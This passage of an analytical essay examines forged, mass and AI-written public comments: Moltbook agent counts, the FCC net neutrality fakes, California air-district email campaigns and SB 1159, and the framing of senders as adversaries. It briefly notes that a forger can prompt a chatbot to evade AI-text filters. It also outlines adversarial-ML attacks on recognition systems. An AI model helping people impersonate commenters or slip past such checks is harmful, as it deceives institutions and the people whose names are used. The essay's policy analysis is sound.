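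Neither case shows thousands of agents running a campaign by themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that people who misuse its models typically combine them with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) recommends measuring the degree to which an operation is a swarm. If people still edit the messages and choose the strategy, for example, "AI-assisted campaign" may be a better term.

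DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion is still in question. According to Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, US officials feared in October 2026 that foreign governments would use AI to plan large campaigns against the midterm elections, but it wasn't clear that any were doing so.

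An attacker would not need many of a swarm's abilities against an institution that counts supporters. Persistent personas matter on a social network, where trust takes time to build, but an online petition may require only a name and an email address, which are much simpler to forge. False supporters would be of little use against a court that decides a legal question on the arguments, although a swarm might still damage public confidence in its ruling.

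### Moltbook

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook in late January 2026 as a discussion site for AI agents, with people invited to watch. Within days it reported more than 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that it found the site's database open to anyone and that the database showed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Anyone could register agents automatically with no limit on the rate, and the site had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI.

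The average is misleading because one person may account for most of the total. Huamani (2026) reported in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, said he had directed his own agent to register a million users. If the 1.5 million included all of those users, the other owners had about 29 agents each.

The number of owners is uncertain too. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes that linking an agent to a human was optional, so some agents may have belonged to people who weren't among the 17,000. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that only about 185,000 of the registered agents, or 12%, had posted or commented.

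In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to find out how many of the active agents were acting on their own. The software that many of them used wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person may prompt one at any time. Li therefore measured how regularly each agent posted. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were regular enough to look autonomous and 54.8% were irregular enough to suggest human involvement. The rest were unclear.

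Timing is indirect evidence, because a person can schedule regular posts and an agent's software can fail. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covered a longer period, concluded that its data could not show whether a given agent was autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one.

Li also found that four accounts had written 32% of all the comments. A check for multiple identities would have done little about them, because each account could have belonged to a different person. Their influence came from how often each one commented. After the platform intervened, their share of comments fell to 0.5%.

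Moltbook had 1.5 million registrations, 185,000 participants and 17,000 known owners, so its size depends on which of these you count. A regulator that announces how many comments it has received should say what it counted.

### Delegation and forgery

Reid and colleagues cite Moltbook as some evidence of identity fabrication. But the site was for agents, and an owner who ran several may have been experimenting without meaning to deceive anyone. Running more than one did break the site's rule of one agent per human, which researchers found trivial to bypass, according to The Decoder's *Moltbook, the thriving social network for AI agents*. On a site without such a rule, a second agent would be deceptive only if it led others to think that a second person was involved.

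Douceur's assumption that each correct entity has one legitimate identity fits institutions badly. A lawyer may file claims for fifty clients, and a professor may answer a consultation once personally and once for a learned society. On a network, the lawyer would look like one entity behind fifty identities, but the filings are legitimate because the clients exist and have authorised them.

The same reasoning applies to AI agents. A shop owner who uses one agent to appeal against a tax bill and another to answer a consultation on parking is delegating, because she takes part in each process once. If three agents answer the parking consultation in her name, officials have more to read but can still count her as one respondent. If the three pose as different shop owners, she has forged at least two identities, even if every argument they make is sound.

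The important questions are whether the person authorised the agents and whether they cause the institution to count her more than once. She does not always have to give her name. A consultation that accepts anonymous comments can still weigh their arguments, but it has no basis for reporting the number of comments as the number of supporters.

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that personal AI tools could help people who lack time or fluency in the language take part in public life, provided that the tools are disclosed and don't impersonate anyone. Reid and colleagues propose binding each agent to a verified human principal, the person it acts for. A reputation system could then disregard a crowd of endorsements from one principal. Moltbook has moved in this direction. Meta agreed to buy the site in March 2026, and Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook* reported that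 a Meta executive described a registry in which agents are "tethered to human owners".

Binding would let people use as many agents as they liked without gaining extra votes, though it requires an identity check that some legitimate users may be unable or unwilling to complete. It also wouldn't ensure that comments were independent. The shop owner might tell her agent to answer every consultation that could affect her business, and so authorise comments she never reads. If a thousand owners did this with agents that ran on the same model, all of them would pass the identity check, and the council might receive a thousand comments that take the same position on parking because one model wrote them all. The council would learn more by asking each owner how many customers arrive by car.

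## Mass, machine-written and falsely attributed comments

US regulators invite public comments whenever they write a rule, much like the council in its parking consultation, and they sometimes receive millions. People often describe this mass commenting in military terms. Farrell and Schneier, in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming*, called one flood of forged comments a "concerted attack" on democracy, and the office of Senator Christopher Cabaldon, a California Democrat, has warned of "expensive bot armies". Such language makes it easy to confuse a forged comment with an automated one, or with a form letter that a real person chose to send.

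### Notice and comment

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency must usually publish a proposed rule and let people submit "data, views, or arguments". It must then consider the relevant points and publish a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose. If someone challenges the rule in court, the agency has to show that it considered and answered any comment that raised a significant issue. The agency therefore has to give much the same answer to a point whether one person or a million people make it.

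The Administrative Conference of the United States is a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. In June 2021 it adopted Recommendation 2021-1, which is not binding and appears in its *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021). The Conference defined three types of comment that agencies find hard to manage:

- *Mass comments* come from members of the public in large volumes, and include organised campaigns of identical or nearly identical letters.
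- *Computer-generated comments* have substantive content that software produced, rather than a person.
- *Falsely attributed comments* carry the name of someone who did not submit them.

These definitions concern the number of comments, the origin of the text and the name each comment is signed with, so a single comment can fit all three.

Of the three, only false attribution is wrong in itself. It harms the person whose name is used, may be a crime, and can deceive the agency, especially when the supposed author claims first-hand knowledge. Mass comments mainly create work for the agency, and the Conference added that it did not consider widespread participation a problem.

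Computer-generated comments are harder to classify. They may mislead an agency, and the law provides for comments from "interested persons", which doesn't include software. But the Conference wrote its definition more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and the definition doesn't clearly cover someone who tells a chatbot her own opinion and submits the letter it drafts.

The Conference recommended a different response to each type. For mass comments, agencies can use software that groups duplicates, or invite organisers to send one letter with many signatures. They should flag computer-generated comments where they can, and consider checking that commenters are human. People who find their names on comments they never sent should be able to have those comments anonymised or removed, even after the deadline. An agency that relies on a falsely attributed comment should keep an anonymised copy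 in the record.

### Are comments votes?

The Conference did not say how much weight an agency should give to the number of comments on each side. Three of its senior fellows discussed this in separate statements, and all agreed that rulemaking is not a plebiscite (a direct public vote).

Richard Pierce blamed mass, machine-written and falsely attributed comments on the public's mistaken belief that rulemaking is a vote. In his view, a comment that merely states support or opposition is worthless to an agency, and the totals aren't a reliable measure of public opinion. Randolph May observed that both sides of one dispute had spent heavily to generate comments, so they must have expected the totals to matter.

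Nina Mendelson defends mass comments. Under the law, people can submit "views" as well as data, and some rules depend on values, such as how much a nearby accessible bathroom matters to the dignity of wheelchair users. In the early 2000s the Coast Guard planned live-fire zones on the Great Lakes for weapons practice, then later abandoned them. Mendelson argues that it would have discovered the public's resistance if it had seriously sought comments. She would treat a large number of comments as a "yellow flag" that should prompt an agency to investigate. She also points out that nobody discounts companies' comments because paid lawyers drafted them, so a person's letter shouldn't count for less because it borrows a campaign group's wording.

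Pierce is right that people who choose to write in are not a representative sample. Mendelson's yellow flag doesn't require one, only that many real people cared enough to write. Forged comments are more damaging if she is right, because an agency following her approach needs to know that the wheelchair user exists, while one following Pierce's can disregard a comment without substance no matter who sent it.

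The Conference advises that an agency may display one copy from a set of identical letters and should count every copy in any total it reports. This is fair to people who signed a form letter and want to know that it arrived, but it also gives campaigners a reason to raise the total.

### The net neutrality docket

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments, a record, when it consulted on repealing its net neutrality rules in 2017. An investigation by New York Attorney General Letitia James found in May 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. According to Arbel's *New York Attorney General* (2021), an Associated Press article, the fake comments came from three sources.

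- A broadband industry group funded a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal.
- A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments against repeal.
- Investigators could not trace another 1.6 million comments against repeal, many of which gave addresses outside the United States.

The industry's campaign hired lead generators, companies that collect consumers' details for marketing. These companies copied names and addresses they already had and claimed that the people had agreed to take part. One company used personal details stolen in a data breach and posted online. Arbel puts the cost at $4.2 million and Pierce puts it at $8.2 million, so each fake comment cost between 50 cents and a dollar.

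Internal documents also show that the industry meant the campaign to suggest "widespread grassroots support" for repeal and give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover". A large total gives an official cover only if people take it seriously. The documents are therefore evidence, at least for this campaign, against Farrell and Schneier's 2018 suggestion that the fake comments were partly meant to devalue public comment in general. Like the people who sent generated stories to Clarkesworld, the industry needed the process to keep running, and it also needed the FCC to report a favorable count.

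The comments overloaded the consultation anyway. May, who has filed comments in every net neutrality proceeding for fifteen years, recalled that the flood often disrupted the FCC's filing system and made it almost impossible to search for comments with useful evidence. His statement also shows how easily the categories are confused, since he described all 22 million as "mass, computer-generated form comments", although the Attorney General had not classed about four million of them as fake.

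James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, and concluded that they had not broken New York law. It criticised the campaign's organisers for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's role. Three of the suppliers agreed to pay $4.4 million, and two years later three more agreed to pay $615,000 (Insurance Journal, 2023).

None of this required a chatbot. Farrell and Schneier wrote in response to the findings that investigators had caught the scheme because it was crude, and that AI could produce far more convincing comments. Their point holds for the text, but the names in the industry's comments came from marketing lists and a data breach, and better software would not give anyone permission to use them.

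### Twenty thousand emails in Los Angeles

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted seven to five to reject two rules meant to move homes from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric heat pumps. The rules would have set sales targets for manufacturers and charged them a fee on each gas appliance. District staff estimated that the cleaner air would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

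Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, although most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which reprints a *Los Angeles Times* investigation from February 2026, traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of the region's gas utility, and he did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid.

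Some of the emails looked odd. One thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Others came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names. The shared address proves little, because a platform that sends letters for its users might well use one address for all of them.

CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies that the company used AI in this campaign but confirms that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. He told a trade magazine that the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its own database. If so, about one in 25 of them sent a message. The company's records of what each person agreed to would show whether the emails were genuine, regardless of whether AI had helped to write them.

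District staff contacted 172 of the people named on the emails to check whether they had sent them. Only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a letter, and three said they knew nothing about one. The district's spokesperson, Rainbow Yeung, gave these figures in an email to Takemura, who reported them in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* Yeung added that there were too few replies to draw a definite conclusion about the whole batch.

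In March 2026, elected officials asked the state's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate this campaign and a similar one near San Francisco, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Takemura reported the same month that no formal investigation had begun.

### What three denials prove

Three out of five is 60%, but a sample of five is compatible with a very wide range of true figures. Statisticians express this range as a confidence interval. To find the lower end of the exact 95% interval, suppose that a share *p* of all the emails were false and that the five people who replied were a random sample. The probability of at least three denials would be

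10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

If about 14.7% of the emails were false, the probability of three or more denials would be 2.5%. If about 94.7% were false, the probability of three or fewer denials would be 2.5%. The interval therefore runs from about 15% to 95%, or roughly 2,900 to 18,900 false emails out of 20,000.

The five people chose to reply and 167 others didn't, so they were not a random sample. Someone whose name had appeared on a stranger's letter might be angry and more likely to answer. If a third of the emails were false and the people named on them were three times as likely to reply as the others, about 60% of the replies would be denials. Denials could also be underrepresented, since people who had never written to the district might take its message for spam. Without any assumption about those who didn't reply, the number of false emails among the 172 could be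 anywhere from three to 170.

The denials are good evidence that some emails were false, even though some people may have clicked a button months earlier and forgotten, but they give almost no indication of how many. If 150 people had replied and 90 had denied sending an email, the share would again be 60%, but the interval would run only from about 52% to 68%. The district would also need replies from most of the people it contacted, because those who didn't reply could still distort the result. Nastri told the board in March 2026 that staff were considering a "more aggressive" check.

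Later accounts of the campaign have made stronger claims. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159* (2026) quotes a letter in which associations of California counties and cities wrote that "many" people had denied knowledge of the emails, and that a consultant had used AI to generate all 20,000. An opinion article in the Star-Telegram described the campaign as "fake grassroots opposition". Some of the opposition may have been fake, but two of the five people who replied said they had sent their letters.

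It is also uncertain whether the emails changed the vote. Insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and Klink said that the platform "made the ultimate difference", though a consultant has a commercial reason to say so. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, according to Klink, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs. A federal prosecutor had warned the board that his office would challenge any penalties on gas appliances. Still, the emails could have changed the outcome by swaying just two of the seven members who voted against the rules.

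Pierce's principle that numbers shouldn't matter suits this board poorly, because some of its members hold elected office and have good reason to ask how many constituents object. If they use that count in a decision, they are assuming that each name stands for a separate person, and this assumption is central to Douceur's work on Sybil attacks.

### The Bay Area emails

The Bay Area Air District, around San Francisco, has rules that would phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. A watchdog group used a public records request to obtain 85 emails that board members had received through Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI. The Sierra Club (2026), an environmental group that campaigns for clean heating, reported that the *San Francisco Chronicle* had confirmed at least ten cases in which the person named had not consented. One of them, Anthony Clewis, said the letter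 "was forged" and that he never wrote it.

Ten confirmed cases out of 85 are stronger evidence of impersonation than three out of 20,000, but the other 75 emails remain unexplained. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, still writes as though none of the 85 came from concerned residents. The Bay Area Council, a business-oriented advocacy group, had paid for the campaign. Green found that the oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, during its wider campaign against the rules. The 85 emails were already public by March, so this payment doesn't show that Chevron funded them. In the spring, the district's staff recommended delaying the water heater rule by a year.

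These emails went privately to board members instead of into a public docket, which made forgery harder to discover. The Administrative Conference's remedy for false attribution depends on people finding their own names, which they can't do if they can't see the letters. When two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, from a campaign that involved CiviClick, the supposed senders had no idea what they were talking about.

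### Impersonation, invented people and organised campaigns

Suppose a campaigner wants ten thousand letters against a rule. If she persuades ten thousand people to each sign a letter, the agency has a lot to process, but the total is accurate and nobody is wronged. If she makes up ten thousand people, the total is false. If she copies ten thousand names from a marketing list, the total is just as false, and she has also attributed statements to ten thousand real people who never made them.

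Invented and copied names both let one party pass as many, so both can serve in a Sybil attack, but an agency might detect them in different ways. A search of an address register could expose many invented people. Copied names would pass that search because they belong to real people, so someone has to ask those people whether they sent the comments. However, a real person may also find the letter sent in their name and complain.

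| Comments | Evidence | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality, 8.5 million for repeal | Companies copied real people's details and falsely claimed their consent | Impersonation on a mass scale |
| Net neutrality, 7.7 million against repeal | One person submitted them all | Sybil attack, and also impersonation if any of the names belonged to real people |
| Net neutrality, 1.6 million against repeal | Investigators judged them fake but found no source | False, but not classifiable further |
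| South Coast, more than 20,000 | Two people confirmed their letters and three denied theirs | Organised participation and probable impersonation, in unknown proportions |
| Bay Area, 85 | At least ten people had not consented | Impersonation in at least ten cases, the rest unknown |

None of these classifications depends on whether software wrote the text.

### California's new law

The California legislature responded with Senate Bill 1159, which Cabaldon wrote. The final votes were 74–0 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), AI systems do not count as a "person" or "member of the public" under several state laws on public records, open meetings and rulemaking. The law also forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a real person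 contacted a government agency.

These parts address different problems. KALW's *New bill would allow local governments to disregard AI-generated submissions* (2026) reported that Cabaldon explained the need for the bill by asking how officials could find "three or four real human beings" among 30,000 automated comments within 48 hours, which is a worry about overload. The ban on false representation addresses impersonation, but only when someone uses AI to do it. A company that copied names from a marketing list onto a form letter without AI would not break this ban, although it might break other laws. If Clevinger's denial is accurate, the same would be true of any forged emails in the South Coast campaign.

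Two civil-society groups opposed the bill because they feared that officials would treat genuine campaigns as fraud. Their arguments appear in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). Oakland Privacy pointed out that advocates regularly send comments in bulk, sometimes by the million, and that these may be legitimate. The bill gave officials no clear criteria for telling them from fraudulent ones. The First Amendment Coalition warned that a city could declare a person to be an AI and then ignore their comment or records request. It also worried for journalists and researchers who use AI to send similar requests to many agencies at once.

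The committee's amendments partly addressed this objection by adding the ban on false representation and protecting people who use AI for their own dealings with government, including people with disabilities who rely on assistive technology. But the protection applies only if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The law doesn't define an ordinary volume, so a reporter who asks every city in California for the same document can't be sure the protection applies.

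The law also lets agencies use software to check whether AI is present. Even an accurate result wouldn't show whether the person named on a comment sent it, because a resident may have read and sent a letter that a chatbot drafted for her, and a forger may have typed one by hand. An agency would have to ask the person named, which isn't always possible. As Oakland Privacy noted, people who comment at local government meetings in California don't have to give their names or addresses, and may use an alias.

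## Who gets called an adversary, and whether the word matters

Much of the writing about suspicious comments distinguishes the public from its attackers, whereas California's new law distinguishes people from software. In June 2026, Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* warned urban planners that AI agents were diluting communities' voices in Los Angeles and elsewhere. It also reported that the South Coast air district had not definitively concluded that AI wrote the emails it received. In the same article, planner Kelly Hickler says online commenting can easily bring in hundreds or thousands of legitimate comments, including from shift workers and people with disabilities.

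The district was considering human verification for every submission, so a defence against the supposed attackers would also apply to a shift worker, although nobody in the article accuses her of attacking anything. "Attack" and "adversary" also have a technical meaning that doesn't imply wrongdoing, and readers can easily mistake it for the everyday one.

### The adversary as a worst case

In cryptography and the design of fault-tolerant computers, an adversary is a worst case. The designer assumes that some part of a system may do anything within stated limits, and tries to prove that the system will still work. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gives the best-known example. Several generals surrounding a city must agree on a plan, communicating only by messenger, although some of them may be traitors who tell different colleagues different things. The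 traitors stand for malfunctioning components. A failing sensor that reports different temperatures to different computers counts as a traitor, even though it has no motive.

Three generals can't solve the Byzantine generals problem if one may be a traitor. Suppose the commander orders a lieutenant to attack, and the other lieutenant says he was ordered to retreat. The first lieutenant knows that either the commander or the other lieutenant is lying, but he can't tell which.

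Three loyal generals can agree on a plan even if a fourth is a traitor. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, who tell one another what they heard, and each follows the majority of the three versions. If one lieutenant lies, the two loyal ones still have two true versions out of three. If the commander is the traitor and tells two lieutenants to attack and one to retreat, all three have the same three versions and make the same choice. In general, more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal.

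The loyal generals can reach agreement without identifying the traitor. Similarly, an agency that answers each distinct argument once doesn't have to decide whether the people who sent copies were hostile.

Leslie Lamport presented the Byzantine generals problem as a story because he had noticed how much attention a puzzle about dining philosophers received. In an account reprinted in *Quote of the day* (2014), he recalls wanting to give the generals a nationality that would offend no readers. He first thought of Albanians, because Albania was then a completely closed society and he doubted any would be around to object. Even in a mathematical puzzle, "traitor" could insult someone if it seemed to describe real people. A court can't avoid this problem by changing a fictional nationality, because its labels apply to the real people who file claims.

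Douceur took "correct" and "faulty" in his Sybil paper from this field, but remarks that "honest" and "deceptive" might be more appropriate. He has a point, because someone who poses as several people is usually trying to mislead. But "faulty" in his model covers any departure from the rules, whatever the reason. Suppose a resident sends a comment from her home email account and, when no confirmation arrives, sends it again from her work account. She may look like two people, and the agency could call what it received "faulty" without accusing her of lying, as it would if it used "deceptive".

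### From assumption to accusation

A designer can assume an adversary without evidence about any particular sender, but accusing someone requires it. An institution can slip from assumption to accusation without anyone deciding to accuse. Suppose a designer assumes that an adversary might send hundreds of comments in an hour from one address, and writes software that puts any such batch in a folder called "adversarial traffic". A disability charity then submits letters from 300 members in one afternoon. The folder's name reflects the designer's assumption, but a clerk may take it as a finding about the charity and report to the board that the agency received 300 adversarial comments.

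A threat model can also settle in advance who can count as an adversary. *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, by the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway (2015), gives the example of differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that removing any one person's data from a database would not make any answer it gives much more or less likely. Rogaway objects that this model treats the database's owner as the good party and the people who query it as the adversary. He thinks the history of data breaches suggests that the main threat comes from the owner, and from anyone who gains access to all the data at once.

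Rogaway put this criticism to Ilya Mironov, an expert in differential privacy. Mironov answered that the roles are abstract and need not match business relationships in the obvious way. A careful organisation might treat its own analysts as "adversaries", he said, and in some versions of the method all participants keep their own data. Rogaway found this sensible but wasn't reassured, because he expected that cost, familiarity and the authorities' wish to hold the data would nearly always lead to a central database.

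Mironov is right about the mathematics, but Rogaway's prediction about what people will build matters more to an institution. A regulator that writes its own threat model will naturally list the ways commenters could harm it. It could also write one from a commenter's point of view, which might list the ways the regulator could lose her letter, publish her address or ignore her argument.

### Secure for whom

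Bruce Schneier has done much to apply security thinking to democracy, and he and three co-authors also warn about where it can lead in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney et al., 2020). They discuss ways of fooling machine-learning systems or extracting information from them, all of which security researchers call "attacks". But a facial recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, and a defence against masks works against both. In 2019 the US military's research agency, DARPA, announced a project to make machine learning safe and "incapable of being deceived". Albert and colleagues point out that DARPA never said whom the systems should be safe from or who might deceive them.

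They give defensible uses for three kinds of attack:

- *Membership inference* tests whether a system's training data included a particular record. Someone could use it to find out whether a facial recognition company had used their photograph, which might help them decide whether they can sue.
- *Adversarial examples* are inputs that someone has altered to change a system's output. A photographer could alter pictures of a protest so that software would be less likely to identify the people in them.
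- *Model inversion* recovers hidden information from a system. It may be one of the few ways to discover whether a lender's software takes account of race or gender.

The paper also describes how a series of ordinary security improvements could lead to harsher surveillance.

1. A state uses facial recognition to suppress a peaceful protest, and dissidents cover their faces with masks.
2. The state adopts software that can recognise partly covered faces. The dissidents switch to clothing designed to confuse it.
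3. The state uses a newly released toolkit to defend against the clothing. The dissidents try 3D-printed glasses that fool the system.
4. The state stops relying on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk.

Each time, the state's engineers fix a known weakness, and by the end the dissidents are easier to track than they were at the start. Albert and colleagues present this as a hypothetical scenario and acknowledge that it may seem far-fetched. Researchers had published work on all the techniques in it, but that doesn't show that any state would go through the whole sequence.

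A consultation differs from this scenario because commenters want the agency to notice them. Still, honest and dishonest senders may respond to a filter in the same way. If an agency flagged letters that sounded as if a chatbot wrote them, a forger would ask the chatbot for a plainer style, and a resident who needs a chatbot because she is writing in her second language might do the same. Staff who saw only that both had changed their style to get past the filter might make it stricter, concluding that both had something to hide.

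The law has a similar difficulty. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) compares tricking a driverless car into misreading a stop sign with wearing make-up that defeats facial recognition. The two rely on similar technical principles, but the first could kill somebody and the second may be a reasonable way to avoid surveillance. The paper applies the main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, to cases like these and finds no clear answer about whether they count as hacking. One result is that researchers who test systems for safety don't always know whether they are breaking the law.

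Albert and colleagues want companies to check how customers will use their products, and to refuse to help resist "attackers" where human rights are at risk. They admit that such voluntary commitments have not worked well against spyware abuse. They don't conclude that engineers should leave systems undefended. For a court or regulator, their most useful advice is that the people who secure a system should ask how it will be used and who will lose something when it becomes harder to evade.

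### Judging AI use by its effect on power

If the technique can't be used to tell good uses of AI from bad ones, another test is needed, and Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose "the power dynamic" in their 2026 essay on Schneier on Security. AI makes power more equal when it helps a citizen describe her experience to a legislator, since rich people have always been able to hire writers. It concentrates power when it helps a company pass off its own letters as the opinions of many individuals.

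An official might try to apply this criterion to the following submissions.

| Submission | Effect on power | Honest about who is speaking? |
|---|---|---|
| A resident asks a chatbot to word her own complaint | More equal | Yes |
| A company sends thousands of letters in other people's names | More concentrated | No |
| A teenager with no backing sends millions of comments under false names | Unclear | No |
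| A large company uses AI to write one letter in its own name | Perhaps more concentrated | Yes |
| A campaign group's members approve and send letters that AI personalised | Depends on the group and its opponents | Yes |

In the first two cases, both tests give the same answer. In the other three, the effect on power is uncertain or misleading, and honesty is the better guide. The company in the fourth row has as much right to comment as the resident. The teenager in the third row resembles the 19-year-old who sent 7.7 million comments in the net neutrality consultation, which were fake despite his lack of power.

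Schneier and Sanders also use honesty as a test. For example, they don't object to job applicants who use AI to polish a CV, but they think lying about identity or experience is unacceptable. They write that the problem comes when AI makes fraud easier. In practice, their argument may depend mostly on this test.

An official would also struggle to find out how powerful a sender is. A letter shows a name and some text, but not who paid for the campaign behind it. Even the *Los Angeles Times* couldn't establish who paid for the campaign behind the South Coast emails. Officials aren't neutral judges of power either, because many commenters are writing to oppose them. If an agency gave less weight to "powerful" opponents, it would be hard to tell whether it did so because of their power or because it disliked criticism.

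The criterion is more useful for choosing rules. A regulator deciding between a filing fee and a requirement that campaign firms name their clients could ask how each would affect people with little money, and could answer without judging any individual sender.

Even this essay, which defends many uses of AI, describes the new submissions as an "offensive" that institutions have met with a "defensive response". Its examples include people who represent themselves in court, most of whom seem to be looking for a remedy. Schneier and Sanders call the resulting arms races "adversarial", meaning that each side keeps adapting to the other. Employers and job applicants can adapt to each other without being enemies.

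### Why designers should still assume the worst

Adversarial thinking can still be justified, because some senders do plan around an institution's rules and can exploit a process that relies on everyone's good faith. The companies that faked comments on net neutrality could use names from marketing lists because no effective check stopped them.

A strategic sender also adapts to being checked, unlike an ordinary fault. A web form that drops the last line of every address will keep doing so while a technician looks for the problem, but a forger who learns that an agency compares wording will vary the wording. An agency that tested its checks only against past errors could greatly overestimate how well they would work against someone who had studied them.

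Thinking about such a person's incentives can reveal weaknesses that aren't obvious. Suppose a campaign firm earns a dollar for each comment it submits, an agency contacts a random 1% of the people named, and each confirmed forgery brings a $200 fine. If everyone contacted replied, the firm would expect to pay $2 in fines for every comment it forged, more than it earned. But only about 3% of the people contacted by the South Coast district replied. At that rate, the expected fine falls to about six cents per forged comment, and the fine for each confirmed forgery would have to be more than $3,400 to make forgery unprofitable. The agency might do better to try to get more replies.

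A check that is equally likely to question any commenter doesn't accuse anybody. Similarly, a bank that requires two employees to open a vault treats all its staff as possible thieves without accusing any of them. An institution can therefore design a process as if any commenter might be an adversary and still presume sincerity when it reads a letter. Problems arise when it reads letters with the same suspicion it used to design the process.

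### Experiments on metaphor

Rogaway believes that how people picture an adversary affects how they think. *Reflecting on the moral character of cryptographic work*, a blog post about his essay, includes the remark that picturing a vast surveillance complex leads to entirely different thought processes than picturing a "red-devil-with-horns". The experiments closest to this psychological claim are about crime.

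Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, asked people to read a short report about rising crime in an invented city, Addison, and suggest what the city should do. Half read that crime was a beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting the city, with the same statistics in both versions. Two coders, who didn't know which version each person had read, sorted the suggestions into enforcement, such as more police or prisons, and reform, such as better schools or less poverty.

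The experiments that followed varied the wording and the task. The last row of the table comes from a later study.

| What the experiment changed | People | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several metaphorical phrases | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| Only the word "beast" or "virus" | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| No metaphor, but readers first gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" | 236 | 64% | 65% |
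| Readers chose which issue to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| The same choice, with the metaphor at the end of the report | 172 | 31% | 36% |
| Readers chose between street patrols and education (2015) | 521 | 61% | 53% |

The third experiment suggests that the words have this effect only when readers apply them to crime. The fifth found no significant difference, so the metaphor may work by shaping how people understand what they read next. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked participants in the first experiment which part of the report had influenced them most, nearly all pointed to the statistics and only 3% to the metaphor. In a follow-up by the same researchers, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, the metaphor influenced even people who couldn't remember it.

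These experiments had no version that described crime literally, so they couldn't show how either metaphor compared with plain language. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) added a version that called crime a "problem" in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* They also tested a text without other suggestive phrases, such as "defense systems have weakened". They found no effect of the metaphor in any of their four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States.

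The first three experiments had about 250 people each, too few to detect a small effect reliably. The fourth had 1,026. Readers ranked five policies, and Steen and colleagues counted how many of each reader's top two were enforcement rather than reform. The average was 1.05 for readers who saw "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem".

In the two experiments that asked for preferences before and after people read the text, readers moved towards enforcement whichever version they saw, from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States. This shift may have been reasonable, because the first question was about large cities in general and the second was about a city with rapidly rising crime. But it suggests that an official who reads about a surge in fake comments may favour stricter checks however the author describes it.

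Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to understand one of the five policies differently. In 2011, people rated neighbourhood watch programmes at 59 on a 100-point scale, slightly closer to enforcement than to reform. By 2014 the rating was 37, on the reform side. Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted neighbourhood watch as reform and combined the relevant data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with new data of their own. In the combined data, 34.0% of readers chose enforcement first after reading "beast", and 29.6% did after reading "virus".

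The new ratings give a reason for this change, but the evidence is weaker because the result depends so much on one ambiguous option. With the old classification, the combined data showed an effect in the opposite direction. The experiment in the last row of the table left that option out and found a gap of just under eight percentage points, less than half the 18-point gap in the first experiment. The metaphor probably has some effect on opinions about crime, but a much smaller one than the 2011 results suggested.

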